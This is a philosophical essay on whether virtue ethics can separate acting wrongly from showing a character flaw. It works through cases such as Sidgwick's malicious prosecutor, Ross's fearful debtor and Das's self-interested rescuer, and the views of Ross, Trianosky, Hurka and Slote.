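# Whether virtue ethics can distinguish acting wrongly from showing a character flaw

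## Right acts, bad motives and the challenge to virtue ethics

Virtue ethics is one of the three main approaches in normative ethics, the part of moral philosophy concerned with how people should act and live. The other two are deontology, which puts duties and rules first, and consequentialism, which puts the results of actions first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Ethics* (2003, revised May 2026) illustrates the difference with someone who plainly needs help. A utilitarian will point out that helping maximizes well-being, a deontologist that a moral rule calls for it, and a virtue ethicist that it would be charitable or benevolent. Philosophers of all three schools discuss virtue, but virtue ethicists differ in refusing to define it through something supposedly more basic, such as good results or the reliable performance of duty. They explain other moral notions through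 virtue and vice.

Virtue ethics goes back to Plato and Aristotle in the West and to Confucius and Mencius in the East. It returned to English-language philosophy after Elizabeth Anscombe's article "Modern Moral Philosophy" (1958), and its defenders have since had to answer the complaint that a theory of good character cannot tell anyone which acts are right. Part of that complaint concerns right acts done for bad reasons. Suppose a man saves a life out of vanity. Most people would say that he did what he should have done, but also that he showed a character flaw. If vice makes acts wrong, it is not obvious why his vanity doesn't make the rescue wrong.

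### Judging the act and judging the person

A *deontic* judgment is a judgment that an act is right, wrong, permissible or obligatory. "Right" here means only "not wrong", so an act can be right without being a duty. Deontic judgments can also be about people. Trianosky (1986), in *Supererogation, Wrongdoing, and Vice*, counts judgments of blameworthiness, culpability and negligence as deontic, because nobody can be to blame in this sense without having done something wrong. An *aretaic* judgment, from the Greek word for excellence, is a judgment of virtue or vice. It can be about a whole person ("she is a coward"), a trait, a motive ("that was spite") or an act ("it was callous of him to leave"). Someone who calls his leaving callous has not said that it was wrong, and the dispute is about whether they are committed to that anyway.

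The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a virtue as a deep and lasting disposition to notice, feel, choose and act in certain ways, and to treat certain considerations as reasons. Someone who deals honestly only for fear of exposure does what an honest person does but lacks the virtue of honesty. A vice, such as cruelty or callousness, is a bad trait of the same kind. Because a trait involves much more than action, a single act is weak evidence of one, especially to an observer who does not know the agent's reasons.

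A motive belongs to a particular occasion. Fink, in *Acting with Good Intentions*, follows the common view that a motive is a basic desire that moves someone to act. If someone drinks coffee to stay awake, and wants to stay awake to finish some work, the motive is the desire to finish the work. An intention is what the agent is trying to do. In English, people usually act *from* or *out of* a motive, and *with* or *on* an intention. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick defined intention more broadly in *Methods of Ethics*. He counted as intended every consequence that the agent foresees as certain or probable, including those the agent does not want. In his example, which works on either definition, a man who commits perjury to save a parent's life has a good motive and a wrong intention.

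Saying that an act "shows a character flaw" could refer to its motive or to a lasting trait, and a person can have one without the other. Trianosky observes that someone under great stress may act insensitively and yet entirely out of character. The motive was vicious on that occasion, but the person has no corresponding vice. Trianosky adds that the excuse "He was not himself" can lift the blame for a wrong act if the man was too upset to appreciate what he was doing. The excuse does little against the charge of cruelty, since it was no less cruel of him to do it in a rage, but it can block the inference from a cruel motive on one day to a cruel character. A person can also show a flaw without a bad motive. A self-absorbed host who fails to notice that a guest is close to tears may have no bad desire at all, but his failure to notice still shows what he is like.

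Philosophers disagree about whether motives or traits are basic. According to Hurka's *Right Act, Virtuous Motive* (2010), those influenced by Aristotle call a motive virtuous only if it comes from a virtuous trait, while a rival school, which includes Hurka, treats passing states of mind as primary and a trait as just a disposition to have them. The puzzle about right and wrong arises on either view. A *right-but-vicious act* is an act that is not wrong but comes from a vicious motive or shows a vicious trait.

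### Aristotle's distinction

The oldest tool for dealing with such acts comes from a puzzle about moral education. Aristotle held that people become just by doing just acts. An objector replies that people who do just acts must be just already, in the way that people who write grammatically already know their grammar. Aristotle, in the *Nicomachean Ethics* (book II, chapter 4), answers that this fails even for grammar, because a man may write something correctly by chance or at another person's prompting. The virtues also differ from the arts. A product of art has its excellence in itself, so that it is enough if the thing turns out well. With virtue the state of the agent counts too, and Aristotle sets three conditions on it:

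- the agent must know what he is doing;
- he must choose the act, and choose it for itself;
- the act must express a formed and stable character.

Knowledge is the only one of these that an art requires. For virtue it matters little, and Aristotle calls the other two all-important.

Aristotle can then judge an act separately from the person who does it. An act is just when it is what a just person would do, but the person who does it is not just "unless he also does it in the spirit of the just". Philosophers now distinguish a *virtuous act*, the kind of act that a virtue calls for, from *action from virtue*, which also comes from a virtuous state of character. Someone who returns a lost purse because a friend nagged him does a just act but meets only Aristotle's first condition, knowing what he is doing. A grasping man who for once returns a purse because it belongs to someone else also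 meets the second, choosing the act for its own sake, but not the third, acting from a firm character.

This makes room for good deeds by people who lack virtue, but it does not solve the problem. Aristotle was thinking of learners, whose motives are unformed, and malice is more than the absence of a settled virtue. "Just" and "temperate" are also aretaic words, so a philosopher needs a further account to get from "that was a just act" to "that was the right act". Modern virtue ethicists disagree about what that account should be.

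### Four cases

Sidgwick takes from Jeremy Bentham the case of a man who prosecutes, from malice, a person whom he believes to be guilty. Some would say that the man does not really act rightly, because even if he has a duty to bring the case, malice should not be what moves him to bring it. Sidgwick grants that people have a duty to get rid of bad motives as far as they can, and that the man can and should resist any temptation to take unfair advantage of his enemy or insult him. But when malice and duty prompt exactly the same action, Sidgwick thinks it absurd to tell the man to leave undone a clear duty that nobody else could perform so properly. He concludes that motives can make an act better or worse, but that judgments of right and wrong, strictly speaking, concern intentions.

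Later writers usually make Sidgwick's man a public official. Hurka says prosecuting might be right whatever the motive, because it stops the defendant from committing further crimes and deters others.

In *The Right and the Good* (1930), W. D. Ross imagines a man who pays a debt only because he fears the legal consequences of not paying. Some people would call the payment right. Others would not, because they think a right act must have some moral value and see none in a payment made out of fear. Ross saw two possible sources of this disagreement. The two sides may mean the same thing by "right" but differ about what an act needs to be right. Or one side may mean "morally obligatory" and the other "morally good", in which case their disagreement is partly verbal. Ross himself uses "right" to mean morally obligatory, which is narrower than "not wrong", and reserves "morally good" for acts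 done from a good motive. In *The Right and the Morally Good*, a commentary that reprints Ross's chapter, Crisp notes that an opponent might praise the repayment but give no praise to the man who made it.

Of the four cases, the debtor is the weakest example of vice, because fear of a lawsuit is a poor reason to pay a debt but hardly a wicked one. The case tests how a theory treats motives that are inadequate rather than vicious.

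In *Virtue Ethics and Right Action* (2003), Ramon Das describes a man who is dating a woman with a young child. The child is drowning in a swimming pool, and the man dives in and saves it. He does not care about the child at all and wants only to impress the mother so that she will sleep with him. Das prefers this case to Sidgwick's prosecutor for two reasons. Professional norms already fix a prosecutor's duty, which obscures the question of where the duty comes from. It is also at least arguable that the rightness of a prosecution has something to do with the prosecutor's character, but it is very hard to believe this about the rescue of a child. Das also thinks that the man *should* jump in, whatever his motive, and that the rightness of the act gives him a reason to do so.

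Critics and defenders of virtue ethics have largely accepted this description. Fink, who tries to defend a form of virtue ethics against the example, agrees that the man intuitively does the right thing. So does *Assessing Recent Agent-Based Approaches to Right Action (and More)* (2020), which argues that such defenses fail. The man's motive is also plainly worse than the debtor's, since he treats a child's life as an opportunity. But he does intend to get the child out of the water, so some philosophers look at his intention instead of his desire.

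Trianosky's example concerns *supererogatory* acts, which are good to do but not required. Somebody asks a neighbour to join a charity drive. The neighbour has no duty to join, and he declines because he has no interest in the cause or would rather get on with some trivial pleasure. Trianosky sets aside any rudeness in the refusal, such as slamming the door, which may be wrong in its own right. In his view, the choice not to help is permissible, but it was callous of the neighbour to make it for that reason.

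A good person in the same circumstances would prosecute the guilty man, pay the debt and save the child, so a philosopher can call these acts right by considering only the acts themselves. But a good person might well have joined the charity drive. An explanation of why the prosecutor, the debtor and the rescuer do nothing wrong may therefore not apply to the refuser.

### Three claims that cannot all be true

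The cases put pressure on virtue ethics because each of the following claims has something to recommend it:

1. Virtue and vice ground all facts about right and wrong.
2. If virtue and vice ground all facts about right and wrong, then an act that shows vice is wrong.
3. Some acts show vice and are not wrong.

The first two claims together entail that every act that shows vice is wrong, which contradicts the third. Any two of the claims are consistent, so a philosopher needs to give up only one.

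The first claim is an ambitious version of the idea that virtue comes first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes virtue ethicists as grounding other normative notions in virtue and vice, but to count a theory as virtue ethics it requires only that virtue not reduce to anything more basic and that virtue and vice explain *some* other normative concepts. Some virtue ethicists want to do without the notion of right action. *Virtuous and right action* (2020) defends a "relaxed" view on which rightness is not a single quality that all right acts share. Someone can thus drop the first claim and remain a virtue ethicist, though their theory will be less unified.

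The second claim draws its appeal from the idea that vice is the source of wrongness, but it may not follow from that idea. All wrongness might come from vice without every trace of vice making an act wrong, just as all of a shop's profit may come from its sales without every sale making a profit. Anyone who rejects the second claim for this reason still has to say which connection with vice does make an act wrong. Linda Zagzebski, one of the philosophers the encyclopedia discusses, includes "an act that expresses a vice" among her definitions of a wrong act. This does not automatically condemn the rescuer, because she judges an act by whether a virtuously motivated person would do that sort of thing, not by the actual person's motives.

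The third claim rests on the cases, of which the rescuer and the refuser give the strongest support. The debtor and the prosecutor give less, because the debtor shows little vice and a determined opponent can dispute whether the prosecutor acts rightly.

Ross, Trianosky and Hurka reject the first claim, since each holds that something other than the agent's virtue or vice determines whether an act is wrong. Michael Slote rejects the third. His *agent-based* account makes an act's rightness depend on the motive behind it, so he concludes that the malicious prosecutor acts wrongly. Rosalind Hursthouse and Christine Swanton both reject the second. On Hursthouse's *qualified-agent* account, a right act is what a virtuous person would characteristically do in the circumstances, and a vicious person can do that too. On Swanton's *target-centred* account, an act can achieve the aims of the relevant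 virtues without coming from a virtuous state.

Hursthouse's position is less clear-cut than this suggests. Van Zyl (2009), in *Accidental Rightness*, places her with Slote among philosophers who think motive is relevant to assessing an act, and against Mill, Kant and Ross, who think an act can be right regardless of motive. A virtuous official would prosecute the guilty man, but not out of malice, so Hursthouse's answer to the case depends on whether "what a virtuous person would do" includes the motive or only the act.

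## The view that rightness does not depend on character

The simplest way to handle the four cases is to deny that virtue and vice determine what is right. On this view, the malicious prosecutor acts rightly because it is his job to prosecute and the defendant is guilty. The malice is a separate fact about the prosecutor. Ross, Trianosky and Hurka all hold some version of this view, but they argue for it differently. Ross argues most directly, claiming that nobody can have a duty to act from a motive.

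### Ross on duties and motives

Ross proposed using *act* for the thing done, such as paying a debt, and *action* for doing it from a certain motive, such as paying a debt out of fear. Acts are right or wrong, and actions are morally good or bad. Doing a right act can therefore be a morally bad action, and doing a wrong act can be a morally good one. Crisp finds the wording awkward because a thing done also seems to be a doing. He suggests that an "act" in Ross's sense is a doing considered apart from its motive.

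Ross's main argument for keeping motives out of duty uses the principle that *ought implies can*, which he takes from Kant:

1. A person ought to do something only if that person can do it.
2. Nobody can produce a motive in themselves, by choice, at a moment's notice.
3. A present duty is a duty to do something here and now.
4. So nobody has a present duty to act from a motive that they lack.

Ross returned to the second step in *The General Nature of What Is Right* (1939), a chapter of his *Foundations of Ethics*. He says that having a motive means thinking an act would have a certain character and wanting to do an act of that character. Someone who acts from love thinks the act would make another person better off and wants to do it for that reason. People cannot produce either the belief or the desire at will, but they can cultivate good motives over time by directing their attention,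 and Ross counts this among their most important duties. A man who always paid his debts and told the truth for purely selfish reasons would have neglected the duty to cultivate good motives, but he would still have done his duty each time he paid.

As it stands, the argument covers only people who lack the good motive. Crisp points out that someone may already have it, and that the right thing for that person to do might be to act from it. Ross had an answer to this by 1939. Suppose a man wishes to help A and also to injure B, and sees a different act that would achieve each. He ought to do the act that would help A. But he already loves A, so feeling that love can't be part of what he still has to do, and the act is his duty because he thinks it will help A. This answer works well when the two motives favor different acts, but when they favor the same act, as they do for a prosecutor who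 feels both malice and a sense of duty, choosing the act does not settle which motive he acts on. Ross then also needs to claim that people cannot choose which of their motives will move them. In 1939 he does call such a choice a psychological impossibility, but he gives little argument for this.

Philosophers also dispute the first step, that "ought" implies "can". Crisp discusses an objection from Philip Stratton-Lake. A man who makes a promise and then, through his own fault, becomes unable to keep it still seems bound by it. A defender of Ross can reply that the man *ought to have* kept himself able to fulfil the promise, which he could have done. Crisp thinks the answer depends on what "ought" means. If "I ought to do this" means that I have reason to do it, the principle looks doubtful, because a man facing a charging tiger has a reason to jump six feet into the air and stay there.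 If it means that I would deserve blame for not doing it, the principle looks better, because it seems unfair to blame people for failing to do what they could not do. Deontic judgments are tied to blame, so Ross can rely on the second meaning, though Crisp still regards the principle as controversial. If Ross's argument succeeds, it threatens Slote's agent-based account.

Ross's second argument concerns only the sense of duty. Suppose it is my duty to pay a debt *from a sense of duty*. The thought that moves me must then be "it is my duty to pay". But on the theory in question this thought is mistaken, because it leaves out the motive. If I correct it to "it is my duty to pay from the sense that it is my duty to pay", the last part leaves out the motive again, and so on without end. Crisp replies that a full account of a person's duty can differ from the thought that should move the person.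 A virtue theorist might say, without contradiction, that we have a duty to help others out of concern for them, and that a good helper thinks about the others and not about this duty. Ross thought it would be odd if we ought to act from some other motive but never from the sense of duty, which he considered the highest. As Crisp notes, many philosophers would now rank something like concern for others highest. The regress therefore does little damage to virtue ethics.

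Ross's remaining arguments are about how people decide what to do. When a woman asks herself what her duty is, she intends to do it because it is her duty. Her motive will be the same whichever act she settles on, so it can't be what makes one act her duty and the others not. When deciding, she will also find that she attends to promises and to other people's welfare. People do sometimes examine their motives before acting, but Ross thinks they do so because a strong desire can distort their judgment. He reads an old story about Plato this way. Plato supposedly told a slave that he would have punished him if he had not been angry. If Plato meant that his anger would make the punishment wrong, he was ignoring whether the slave deserved it. More probably, he did not trust his own judgment while angry.

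Ross also compares two acts. The first would give a great deal of pleasure to many people and a little pain to someone I dislike, and I know that malice would be part of my motive. The second would give much less pleasure but hurt nobody, and I would do it from benevolence alone. If motives helped to make acts right, I would have to ask whether the purer motive was worth the lost pleasure. Ross thinks that nobody reasons like this, and the prosecutor would indeed seem self-absorbed if he let a guilty man go to avoid acting from a bad motive. This is better evidence than either of the first two arguments because it doesn't rely on a contested principle about ability. But it concerns only the agent's own deliberation, and an observer who knows why the prosecutor acted might still call the prosecution wrong.

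### Excuses nobody should need

Trianosky starts from how people make excuses, rather than from whether they can choose their motives. If people deserve blame only for failing to do what is obligatory, and the point of an excuse is to deflect blame, then nobody needs an excuse for declining something supererogatory. Yet people who decline to help with a charity telethon say "Sorry, I'm busy that day", sometimes when it isn't true. On those assumptions, it should be enough to say that they would rather save up for a new tennis racket, but most people would be embarrassed to say so.

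One explanation is that charity is an *imperfect duty*, which leaves people free to choose when and how much to give. People would then make excuses so that the person asking doesn't read too much into a single refusal. Trianosky replies that the embarrassment remains even when the person asking knows the person refusing has already done more than enough. "I gave last week" still sounds feeble, especially to someone who is clearly doing more than duty requires.

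Trianosky himself thinks people make these excuses to ward off an aretaic judgment. They do not want to seem frivolous or callous for declining, and they can seem so without having done anything wrong. The excuses alone prove only that people fear such criticism, and they might fear it even if it were always unfair. Trianosky therefore needs cases in which someone deserves the criticism even though the act is permissible.

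Trianosky does not think the usual examples of doing the right thing for the wrong reason show that a right act can have a vicious motive. In one, a man spreads stories about Ralph's sordid past to ruin him, but only wins Ralph sympathy. In another, Mayor Daley gives money to an orphanage to manipulate public opinion before an election. In a third, someone puts his own welfare first and refuses to run into a burning building to save a child. Trianosky says this refusal reveals a shortcoming, because a fully virtuous person would have gone in, but not a vice. Ralph's enemy and the mayor do have vicious motives, but their motives are vicious because each man's plan includes a wrong act. The enemy intends to ruin Ralph, and the mayor uses the gift to deceive the public. The conflict between a right act and a vicious motive is therefore only apparent.

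Several other cases fit this diagnosis. In his 1939 chapter, Ross imagines a man who repays a debt in order to tempt his creditor into reckless speculation. Hurka describes a woman who repays a heroin addict, hoping that he will spend the money on drugs and die of them. Das's rescuer also fits if he means to pretend to the mother that he cares about her child.

Sidgwick's prosecutor does not fit as easily. He wants his enemy to suffer, but the suffering he aims at is a lawful punishment for something the man did. If he plans nothing beyond that, there is no wrong act that could make his malice vicious, yet it is still vicious. Trianosky seems to dismiss the standard cases too quickly, but this does not weaken his conclusion, which the prosecutor also supports.

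Trianosky relies on the example of a neighbour who refuses to join a charity drive. He accepts Stephen Darwall's point that it may be wrong for the neighbour to state his reasons aloud, however politely, because doing so belittles the person who asked. But in that case the statement is wrong, and the choice not to help is still permissible.

Trianosky adds two cases in which people insist on their rights. A creditor refuses to forgive a debt, although he knows that the debtor needs the money a good bit more than he does. A homeowner sells to the highest bidder rather than to the people who need the house most, who bid only a few thousand dollars less. Each can correctly say, "I had every right to do what I did." Trianosky thinks this answers a charge of wrongdoing but not a charge of having a cold and legalistic attitude to morality, so the two can be cold without having acted wrongly. Shylock,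 the moneylender in *The Merchant of Venice*, could not answer a charge of wrongdoing this way, because what he proposes to do is wrong.

A character flaw may show only in what someone refuses to do. Trianosky imagines a man who fulfils every obligation but shows no concern for others once his obligations end. He compares the man to the Pharisees of the New Testament and suspects that the man's apparent concern for others when doing his duty is a sham.

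### Whether the refusals are free of wrongdoing

The philosopher Gerald Postema suggested to Trianosky that the creditor and the seller might be acting wrongly by doing what they have a right to do *for cold-hearted reasons*. Trianosky replies that anyone who judges this to be wrong must first have judged it to be vicious, so the judgment of wrongdoing derives from the judgment of vice. This reply supports his claim that a judgment of vice does not require a prior judgment of wrongdoing, but it does not show that the seller's choice is permissible, because a wrong that derives from a vice is still a wrong. Some virtue ethicists would welcome the reply, since they think wrongness does derive from vice. To resist them, Trianosky has to hold that the seller's duty concerns the sale and not the reasons for it, and for that he needs an argument like Ross's.

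Trianosky notices that "I was within my rights" can mean either that I had no obligation to act otherwise or that other people had an obligation not to interfere. Only the first meaning implies that the act was permissible. He thinks that people who say it to defend their conduct mean the first, which is probably true, but they may be mistaken about what their rights entitle them to. According to *Defending the right to do wrong*, personal autonomy requires some protection against interference even for people who are violating their own obligations. If so, the creditor could have a right to collect his money and still act wrongly in collecting it.

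Bolinger (2017), in *Revisiting the right to do wrong*, argues that autonomy does not require a right to do wrong, because people can make morally significant choices and develop their characters so long as some of the acts open to them are morally better than others, even if all are permissible. This helps Trianosky, because the creditor's refusal can then be the worse of two permissible acts. But he still has to show that the refusal is permissible, and the creditor's legal or moral right to the money doesn't establish that.

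Hallie Liberto draws a related distinction, between violations of rights and "mere wrongs". Atkins and Nance (2015), in *Defending the Suberogatory*, report her example of someone who lets a toddler drown to save an expensive suit. In her view this is impermissible although it violates nobody's rights, and a similar verdict might apply to the creditor. Atkins and Nance object that on her account an act can be forbidden even when nobody has any moral reason to prevent it. The dispute is about whether any acts are *suberogatory*, that is, bad to do but not forbidden.

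Imperfect duties raise a different doubt about the neighbour's refusal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supererogation* (2002, revised March 2024) describes Susan Hale's view that all supposedly supererogatory acts are really imperfect duties, so that money for a pleasant holiday ought to go to people who are suffering. On this view the neighbour may well have a duty to help, but few people find the view intuitive. A milder proposal goes back to Kant, who sometimes defined imperfect duties as duties to adopt certain ends. A man who took no interest at all in people in need would then be failing in a duty, whether he agreed or refused to help on any one occasion.

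Trianosky answered the objection about imperfect duties with the example of a volunteer who has already done plenty. But that volunteer's refusal hardly looks callous. The more callous a refusal looks, the more likely the person is to have neglected the duty to care about others. Trianosky can reply that this neglect happened over years and does not make tonight's refusal wrong. Ross would agree, since he thinks people can have a duty to cultivate concern for others but not to feel it on demand. The neighbour's case therefore still works as an example, but it may involve a past wrong that Trianosky does not mention.

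Trianosky relies on "our shared moral convictions" for the claim that the creditor and the seller do nothing wrong. Murray and co-authors have since studied how people use "wrong" and "permissible", in four experiments with 1,438 participants. The participants judged some behaviours to be both morally wrong and permissible. Their judgments about individual rights predicted what they called permissible but not what they called wrong, and their assessments of character predicted what they called wrong but not what they called permissible. These results support Trianosky's idea that people judge what someone may do separately from what it reveals about them. They fit less well with the idea that people use "wrong" only for the first kind of judgment. People who agree that the seller acted within his rights may still call the sale wrong, even though a philosopher can stipulate that "wrong" means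 "not permissible".

### Harsh and lenient standards of vice

An opponent could accept all of Trianosky's examples and still look for a general link between vice and wrongdoing. Perhaps callousness is a vice because callous people tend to do wrong, even if a particular callous choice is permissible.

In answer, Trianosky first ranks the motives that someone might have on a given occasion, from the fully virtuous down through greater and greater shortcomings. A *standard of vice* marks the point at which a shortcoming is great enough to be vicious. A harsh standard puts that point near the top, so that almost any shortcoming is a vice, and a tolerant standard puts it far down. Principles of wrongdoing specify which acts are forbidden, and two people could accept the same prohibitions but disagree about where vice begins.

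Trianosky describes two kinds of morality in which this would happen. In the "liberal" model, social conventions determine which acts are wrong, because other people have to decide how to respond to outward behaviour. Motives are a more intimate matter, so individuals choose how strictly to judge their own. Someone might tell a close friend, "You acted within your rights, but your motives were far from ideal," and let the friend decide whether those motives were vicious. In a more conservative version, everyone must count as vices at least those traits that are suitably connected with serious wrongdoing. Trianosky does not claim that the liberal model describes our own morality accurately, but he thinks it could explain why saintly people condemn themselves for failings that nobody else would criticize. In his "moralistic" model, each society sets a public standard of vice instead of leaving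 it to individuals, and two societies with the same prohibitions may set different standards.

The argument shows that a list of prohibitions does not by itself determine how much insensitivity is too much. It will not persuade someone who believes in a single correct standard of vice, because they will say one of the two societies is mistaken. It also weakens Trianosky's own examples. By a tolerant standard, a homeowner who takes the highest bid shows only a shortcoming. The neighbour who feels nothing for people in need is a better example, since his indifference would be acceptable by fewer standards.

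Trianosky claims only "partial autonomy" for virtue and vice, and he does not think that an ethics of virtue can do without a theory of right action. His description of the fully virtuous person depends on one. Such a person does both what morality requires and what it only recommends, so something other than that person's conduct must distinguish the two. *Virtue Theory, Ideal Observers, and the Supererogatory* points out that a virtue ethicist who defines right acts as those a virtuous person would do has no readily available way to draw this distinction.

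### Hurka's common root

If vice and wrongdoing are so loosely connected, we need to explain why good people mostly act rightly. Sidgwick and G. E. Moore explained it by defining virtuous motives as those that tend to lead to right acts. Virtue ethicists such as Slote and Hursthouse instead define right acts through virtue. Hurka thinks that neither definition is needed. He suggests that virtue and rightness go together because each has its own connection with some third thing. Similarly, smokers may drink more than non-smokers although neither habit causes the other, since a fondness for parties could lead people to do both.

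In the consequentialist version of Hurka's account, the third thing is what is good or bad in itself. He assumes for illustration that pleasure and knowledge are good and that pain and false belief are bad. A right act is one that produces the greatest possible surplus of good over bad. Virtue is a matter of attitude and consists in loving good things and hating bad ones. Malice is a vice because it is a love of another person's pain, which is bad. Indifference can also be a vice. A soldier who helps to liberate a concentration camp and feels only as much distress as he would at a friend's hangnail has the right kind of attitude, but so little of it that he is callous.

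People should also care about things in proportion to their value. If one pleasure is ten times greater than another, an ideally virtuous person wants it ten times as much. Someone whose desires were all in proportion, and who had every relevant true belief, would always want the greater good more and would therefore always act rightly by producing it.

Few if any people are like this, so Hurka considers a woman who is slightly selfish and cares 30 percent more about her own good than about other people's. Suppose she can either have nine units of good for herself or give ten to somebody else. To her, the nine are worth 9 × 1.3 = 11.7, which is more than ten, so she takes them. By consequentialist standards she acts wrongly, because ten is more than nine. If she can have only seven, they are worth 7 × 1.3 = 9.1 to her, so she gives the other person ten and acts rightly.

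She starts taking the benefit herself at 10 ÷ 1.3, or about 7.7 units. Below that she rightly gives way, and above ten units she is right to take it, so she acts wrongly only between those two figures. That range widens as selfishness grows, and someone who counted her own good double would act wrongly from just above five units. This is how the account explains why reasonably good people act rightly much of the time. Hurka assumes that caring 30 percent more about oneself is not bad enough to be a vice, so the woman who takes the nine units acts wrongly without showing one. The man whose motive for rescuing a child is vicious does the reverse, acting rightly while showing a vice.

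The example depends on a demanding idea of rightness. Most people would not think it wrong to keep nine units of one's own good when someone else could have had ten. On the consequentialist version, Trianosky's neighbour would likewise act wrongly whenever joining the charity drive would do more good. Hurka also offers a deontological version, which builds on Ross. In this version, the third thing is rightness itself, along with the features that tend to make acts right or wrong, such as keeping a promise or telling a lie. A virtuous person is drawn to each feature or put off by it in proportion to its moral weight, and so would be mildly averse to telling a white lie but would tell it to save many lives. This version fits ordinary judgments better, but to hold that the neighbour does not act wrongly, Hurka would still have to add that people may sometimes do less good than they could.

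In the consequentialist version, motives can still affect rightness, because virtue is among the goods an act can involve and vice among the evils. Hurka considers someone who can produce a slightly greater good, but only from malice, or a slightly lesser good from benevolence. He admits that an observer might judge it better on balance for this person to produce the lesser good, but doubts that the person could sensibly reason the same way. If the thought that one option is better overall can move them, the thought that one outcome is better should be able to move them too, and they would not need malice to produce it. Hurka also holds that an attitude always matters less than its object, so that my compassion for your pain is less good than your pain is bad. Malice could therefore change which option is better overall only when the alternatives were close. Rightness would still depend on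 motive in those cases, so someone who wants to keep the two as separate as Ross did would do better with the deontological version.

A virtue ethicist can attack the consequentialist version by denying that pleasure is good independently of virtue. Pleasure in another person's pain, for instance, does not seem good at all. Hurka answers that it is good as pleasure and bad as malice, and that the bad usually outweighs the good. If the virtue ethicist is right that only a virtuous person's pleasures are good, then virtue helps to determine what is good. Hurka's theory, if correct, has its own unity, but that unity does not come from virtue.

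### Wrong acts done from good motives

If motive and rightness are separate, good motives should sometimes lead to wrong acts. Hurka changes Sidgwick's case to make this point. A prosecutor wants to protect the public and sincerely believes, on good evidence, that the defendant is guilty. But the defendant is innocent, and punishing him will do more harm than good. Hurka says the prosecutor has a virtuous motive but does something objectively wrong. He counts this against Slote and Hursthouse, whom he reads as holding that an act done from a virtuous motive is always right. In his deontological parallel, a woman keeps what she innocently but falsely believes is a binding promise, and so fails to bring about some significant good.

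Hurka's verdict depends on the word "objectively". Philosophers who judge acts by the evidence available at the time would say that the prosecutor acted rightly and that the result was terrible. Ross leans toward this view in his 1939 chapter, where he says that it is my duty to help A because I *think* the act will promote A's welfare. By that test, the prosecutor did his duty. Someone could therefore reject Hurka's verdict without supposing that good motives make acts right, so this case is weaker evidence for separating rightness from motive than the case of the malicious prosecutor.

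Hurka also describes a prosecutor who could easily have found proof of the defendant's innocence but did not look for it. Her act is wrong by either test. But this time Hurka does find fault with her motives, because someone who really cared about not harming the innocent would have looked.

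## The view that the agent's motive decides whether the act is right

Hurka judges a motive by whether its object is good or bad. Michael Slote instead starts from the judgment that some motives are admirable and others deplorable, and derives from it which acts are right and wrong. He introduced this agent-based account in *Agent-Based Virtue Ethics* (1995) and developed it in the book *Morals from Motives* (2001). It commits him to denying that an act can be right but vicious, at least where the vice lies in the motive.

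### What Slote takes as basic

Slote holds that an act is right if and only if it expresses a virtuous motive, or at least does not express a vicious one. Swanton (2001), in *A Virtue Ethical Account of Right Action*, and van Zyl, in *In defence of agent-based virtue ethics*, both state his view this way, although van Zyl finds it hard to locate a precise formula in Slote's own writing. In his 2001 book, Slote says that good motivation involves benevolence or caring about other people's well-being, and that bad motivation involves malice or "indifference to humanity".

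Slote most admires balanced caring. A father who loves his two children gives each a substantial share of his attention, even if one would benefit more from it. Slote thinks a good person keeps a similar balance between the people close to them and human beings in general. He thinks people can see that this kind of caring is admirable, and that a theory of right action can start there. He does not defend it by its results or by a moral rule.

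Critics doubt that this view can distinguish acting wrongly from showing a character flaw. Copp and Sobel (2004), in *Morality and Virtue*, ask whether someone with balanced concern might kill innocent strangers to save a person they love. Nobody would admire such a character, but this seems to be because we already think the killing is wrong. Slote could reply that we condemn the killer for caring too little about strangers. He would then have to say how much caring is enough without first asking which acts it would lead to. Athanassoulis (2002) raises a related doubt about justice in a review of Slote's book, also titled *Morals from Motives*. A teacher may care a great deal about a student who will be distressed to fail, but must still give the mark that the work deserves.

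Slote prefers his view to Aristotle's because he thinks Aristotle's followers argue in a circle. They hold that a virtuous person sees what is right and does it for that reason, but virtue cannot consist partly in an ability to see what is right if an act is right only because a virtuous person would do it. Cox (2006), in *Agent-based theories of right action*, gives the example of equity, which Aristotle treats as a capacity to perceive what would be fair in a legal case. This explanation requires a prior idea of fairness. An Aristotelian could instead define the virtues as the traits people need to flourish, but Slote doubts that anyone can describe flourishing without mentioning right action. He avoids the circle by treating good motives as good in themselves.

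Slote also thinks that luck should not decide whether someone has acted rightly. If a benevolent woman finds out what she can and takes care, he says, nobody can accuse her of acting immorally, however badly she ends up hurting the people she was trying to help. In a passage that Van Zyl quotes, he adds that if we judged acts simply by their effects, we could not tell the acts we admire from "slips on banana peels" that happen to do good. This is a reason not to judge acts by their actual results alone, but it has less force against Ross, who by 1939 was judging acts by what the agent thinks they will achieve.

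Swanton asks whether we should call an act right when a foolish person does it with the best of motives. Slote answers that someone who truly wants to help will want to know the facts, so intellectual arrogance spoils the motive. But Swanton points out that people can be unaware of their own ignorance without being arrogant.

Slote's criterion contains two standards, and the four cases depend on the lower one. Doviak (2010), in *A New Form of Agent-Based Virtue Ethics*, takes Slote to call an act "right" if its motive is good, and "permissible" if its motive is either good or neutral. An act is wrong if its motive is bad, and obligatory if it is the only permissible act open to the agent. A man who buys milk because he has run out expresses no virtue, but his motive is not bad, so he does nothing wrong. The debtor who pays for fear of a lawsuit probably acts permissibly too.

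The prosecutor and the rescuer do not act wrongly. The neighbour who stays out of the charity drive because he is indifferent to people in need does not seem to act wrongly either. Trianosky calls his refusal callous but permissible. Slote cannot accept this verdict, because on his view a bad motive is enough to make an act wrong.

### The prosecutor's duty

Slote knows that most people think the malicious prosecutor acts rightly, but he does not treat intuition as decisive. He also thinks his verdict is less strange than it sounds, because he does not conclude that the prosecutor should drop the case. If the man were so horrified by his own malice that he decided not to prosecute, Slote thinks this too would probably show a bad motive, since someone who cared enough about his job and its contribution to society would go ahead. The man therefore has a duty to prosecute, but if he does so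 from malice, Slote calls this "doing one's duty for the wrong reasons and thus acting wrongly".

Slote's best defence is that he can agree with his critics that the man should prosecute and that the man's malice is bad. The two sides then seem to disagree only about which of these facts should decide whether we call his act "wrong".

Michael Brady argues in "Against Agent-Based Virtue Ethics" (2004) that Slote is not entitled to this defence. Slote infers the duty to prosecute from the fact that it would be wrong not to. But prosecuting from malice is also wrong, so by the same reasoning the man has a duty *not* to prosecute, and his malice seems to remove his original duty. Brady adds that Slote has changed his test. An act's moral status should depend on the motive that the act itself expresses, but Slote has made the duty to prosecute depend on the motive that the man would express by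 not prosecuting.

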